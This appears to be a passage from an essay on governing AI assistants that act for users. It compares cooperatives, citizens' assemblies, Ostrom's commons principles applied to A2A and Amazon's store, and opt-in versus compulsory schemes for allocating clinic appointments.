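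Krier makes the main case against relying on the state. He argues that officials can't know what each household needs, so they write blunt rules, which organized interests learn to bend in their favor. His example is a London neighborhood where he once lived, which annoyed taxi drivers and shopkeepers by keeping cars out at certain times. With assistants, taxis could pay a fee to cut through, which would probably work better than a flat ban. But somebody first has to give the residents the right to charge for a public street, and a city council has a better claim to do that than the residents do.

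### Cooperatives and assemblies of users

Users could also make the rules themselves. A cooperative of patients might own the mediator or clearinghouse that serves them. For larger questions, a citizens' assembly of randomly chosen people could hear evidence and recommend a rule. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens before its 2018 referendum on abortion. In a small precedent for AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result, but the participants' role was advisory because Anthropic still decided what to do with their answers.

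An assembly suits questions such as how much Chloe should get for her flexibility, because its members have time to hear from patients like her. The main objection to such bodies is that few people take part. Cooperatives tend to end up controlled by their most active members, and nobody can vote an assembly's members out. Assistants could vote on behalf of busy users, but those in Anthropic's book swap had only a rough idea of what their users liked to read, and opinions on medical priority are probably harder to guess.

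### Ostrom's principles as a test

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had governed for generations. In Törbel, a Swiss village, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. The rule limited grazing, and neighbors could easily check it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight principles that these lasting arrangements shared.

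Krier cites her work as evidence that communities can manage without rules from above. But the people she studied usually knew each other and depended on the same resource for decades. Her principles describe what made self-government work under those conditions, so they are a useful test for bodies that claim to act for a community. The table applies them to A2A's steering committee and to Amazon's store.

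| Principle | A2A | Amazon's store |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Clear for voters, while anyone may use the protocol | Clear, since Amazon decides which assistants may enter |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Good, because users of the protocol set most rules themselves | Designed for the store, with one set of conditions for very different shoppers |
| A say for those affected | Eight companies vote, and anyone may contribute | Amazon decides |
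| Monitors who answer to users | Open meetings, but no monitoring of assistants | Close monitoring by Amazon's own staff |
| Penalties that rise in steps | None for assistants that misbehave | A request, then a block or a lawsuit |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | For technical questions only | For outside assistants, mainly the courts |
| Freedom to make its own rules | Yes | Yes, within the law |
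| Small bodies within larger ones | Part of a foundation with related standards | One company |

Amazon does better than A2A on penalties because it asked both Meta and Perplexity to stop before it acted. But it does badly on disputes. The Perplexity case is more than a year old and has not reached trial, while the farmers who share Valencia's irrigation canals, another of Ostrom's cases, can take a complaint to a water court that meets every Thursday.

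Neither gives enough of a say to those affected. A2A could improve this fairly easily, because its committee is due to change anyway and could add seats for consumer groups and small businesses such as clinics. The test fits A2A less well in one respect, since a protocol doesn't run out when people use it. The principles matter most for whoever assigns the clinic's appointments, because those are limited.

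### Opt-in, opt-out and compulsory schemes

In 1748 the philosopher David Hume argued against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea. A patient who must accept a scheme or go without a doctor is in a similar position. But some schemes fail if people can easily stay out.

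Pigou's two roads show why. Suppose some of the 100 drivers join a scheme in which members take turns so that half of them use the wide road each morning, while outsiders drive as they like. With 60 members, 30 take the wide road and the other 70 drivers share the narrow one, which then takes 42 minutes. Members average 51 minutes, 9 fewer than before, while outsiders take 42 minutes and save 18. Outsiders save twice as much as members whatever the size of the scheme, so members keep leaving until almost nobody is left. An optional toll would fail for the same reason.

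An opt-out scheme, which includes everyone who doesn't object, usually keeps more members than an opt-in one. Since 2012 British employers have enrolled most workers in pensions automatically, and only about one in ten opts out. The difference relies on inertia, which assistants may remove. Chloe's assistant can work out that she loses 5 points by joining the urgency scheme and opt out immediately. Those who stayed in by default would then mostly be people without an assistant, who may be least able to tell whether the scheme suits them.

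Rules that bind one side of a market can also compel the other side to take part. Since 2013, an American hospital program that uses the residency match has generally had to fill all its positions through a national match. No law makes students enter, but those who refuse have few other ways to train as doctors. Their consent therefore does little to justify the match, whose legitimacy depends more on its published procedure, its good results and the protection Congress gave it in 2004.

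The four arrangements need different degrees of participation.

| | Users | Providers | How a user can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse, priority by arrival or lottery | Opt-in | Most must take part | Use slots reserved for outsiders |
| Clearinghouse, priority by urgency | Compulsory, or opt-in with compensation for flexible users | Most must take part | Use reserved slots, or appeal |
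| Prices | Compulsory for crowded options | Each can start alone | Take a free slot at a quiet time |
| Shared data | Nothing to join | May need a duty to publish | Ignore the feed |
| Negotiation | Opt-in for each deal | Must allow users to trade bookings | Keep the current slot |

For shared data, rules can place the whole duty on providers. The United States already requires most transit agencies with fixed routes to publish their timetables in the GTFS format, and riders don't have to sign up for anything.

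Reserving slots for patients who stay out of a clearinghouse can let them refuse to join without giving them an advantage. Suppose 90 of the 100 patients join a clearinghouse for the 80 appointments and ten stay out. If the clearinghouse fills all 80 overnight, the outsiders get nothing, so almost everyone has to join. If the outsiders may book first, they all get appointments and the members' chances fall to 78 percent, which gives members a reason to leave. Reserving eight slots for the outsiders gives both groups an 80 percent chance. The clinics would have to adjust the number as people join or leave, and publish it so that patients can check that refusing doesn't lower their chances.
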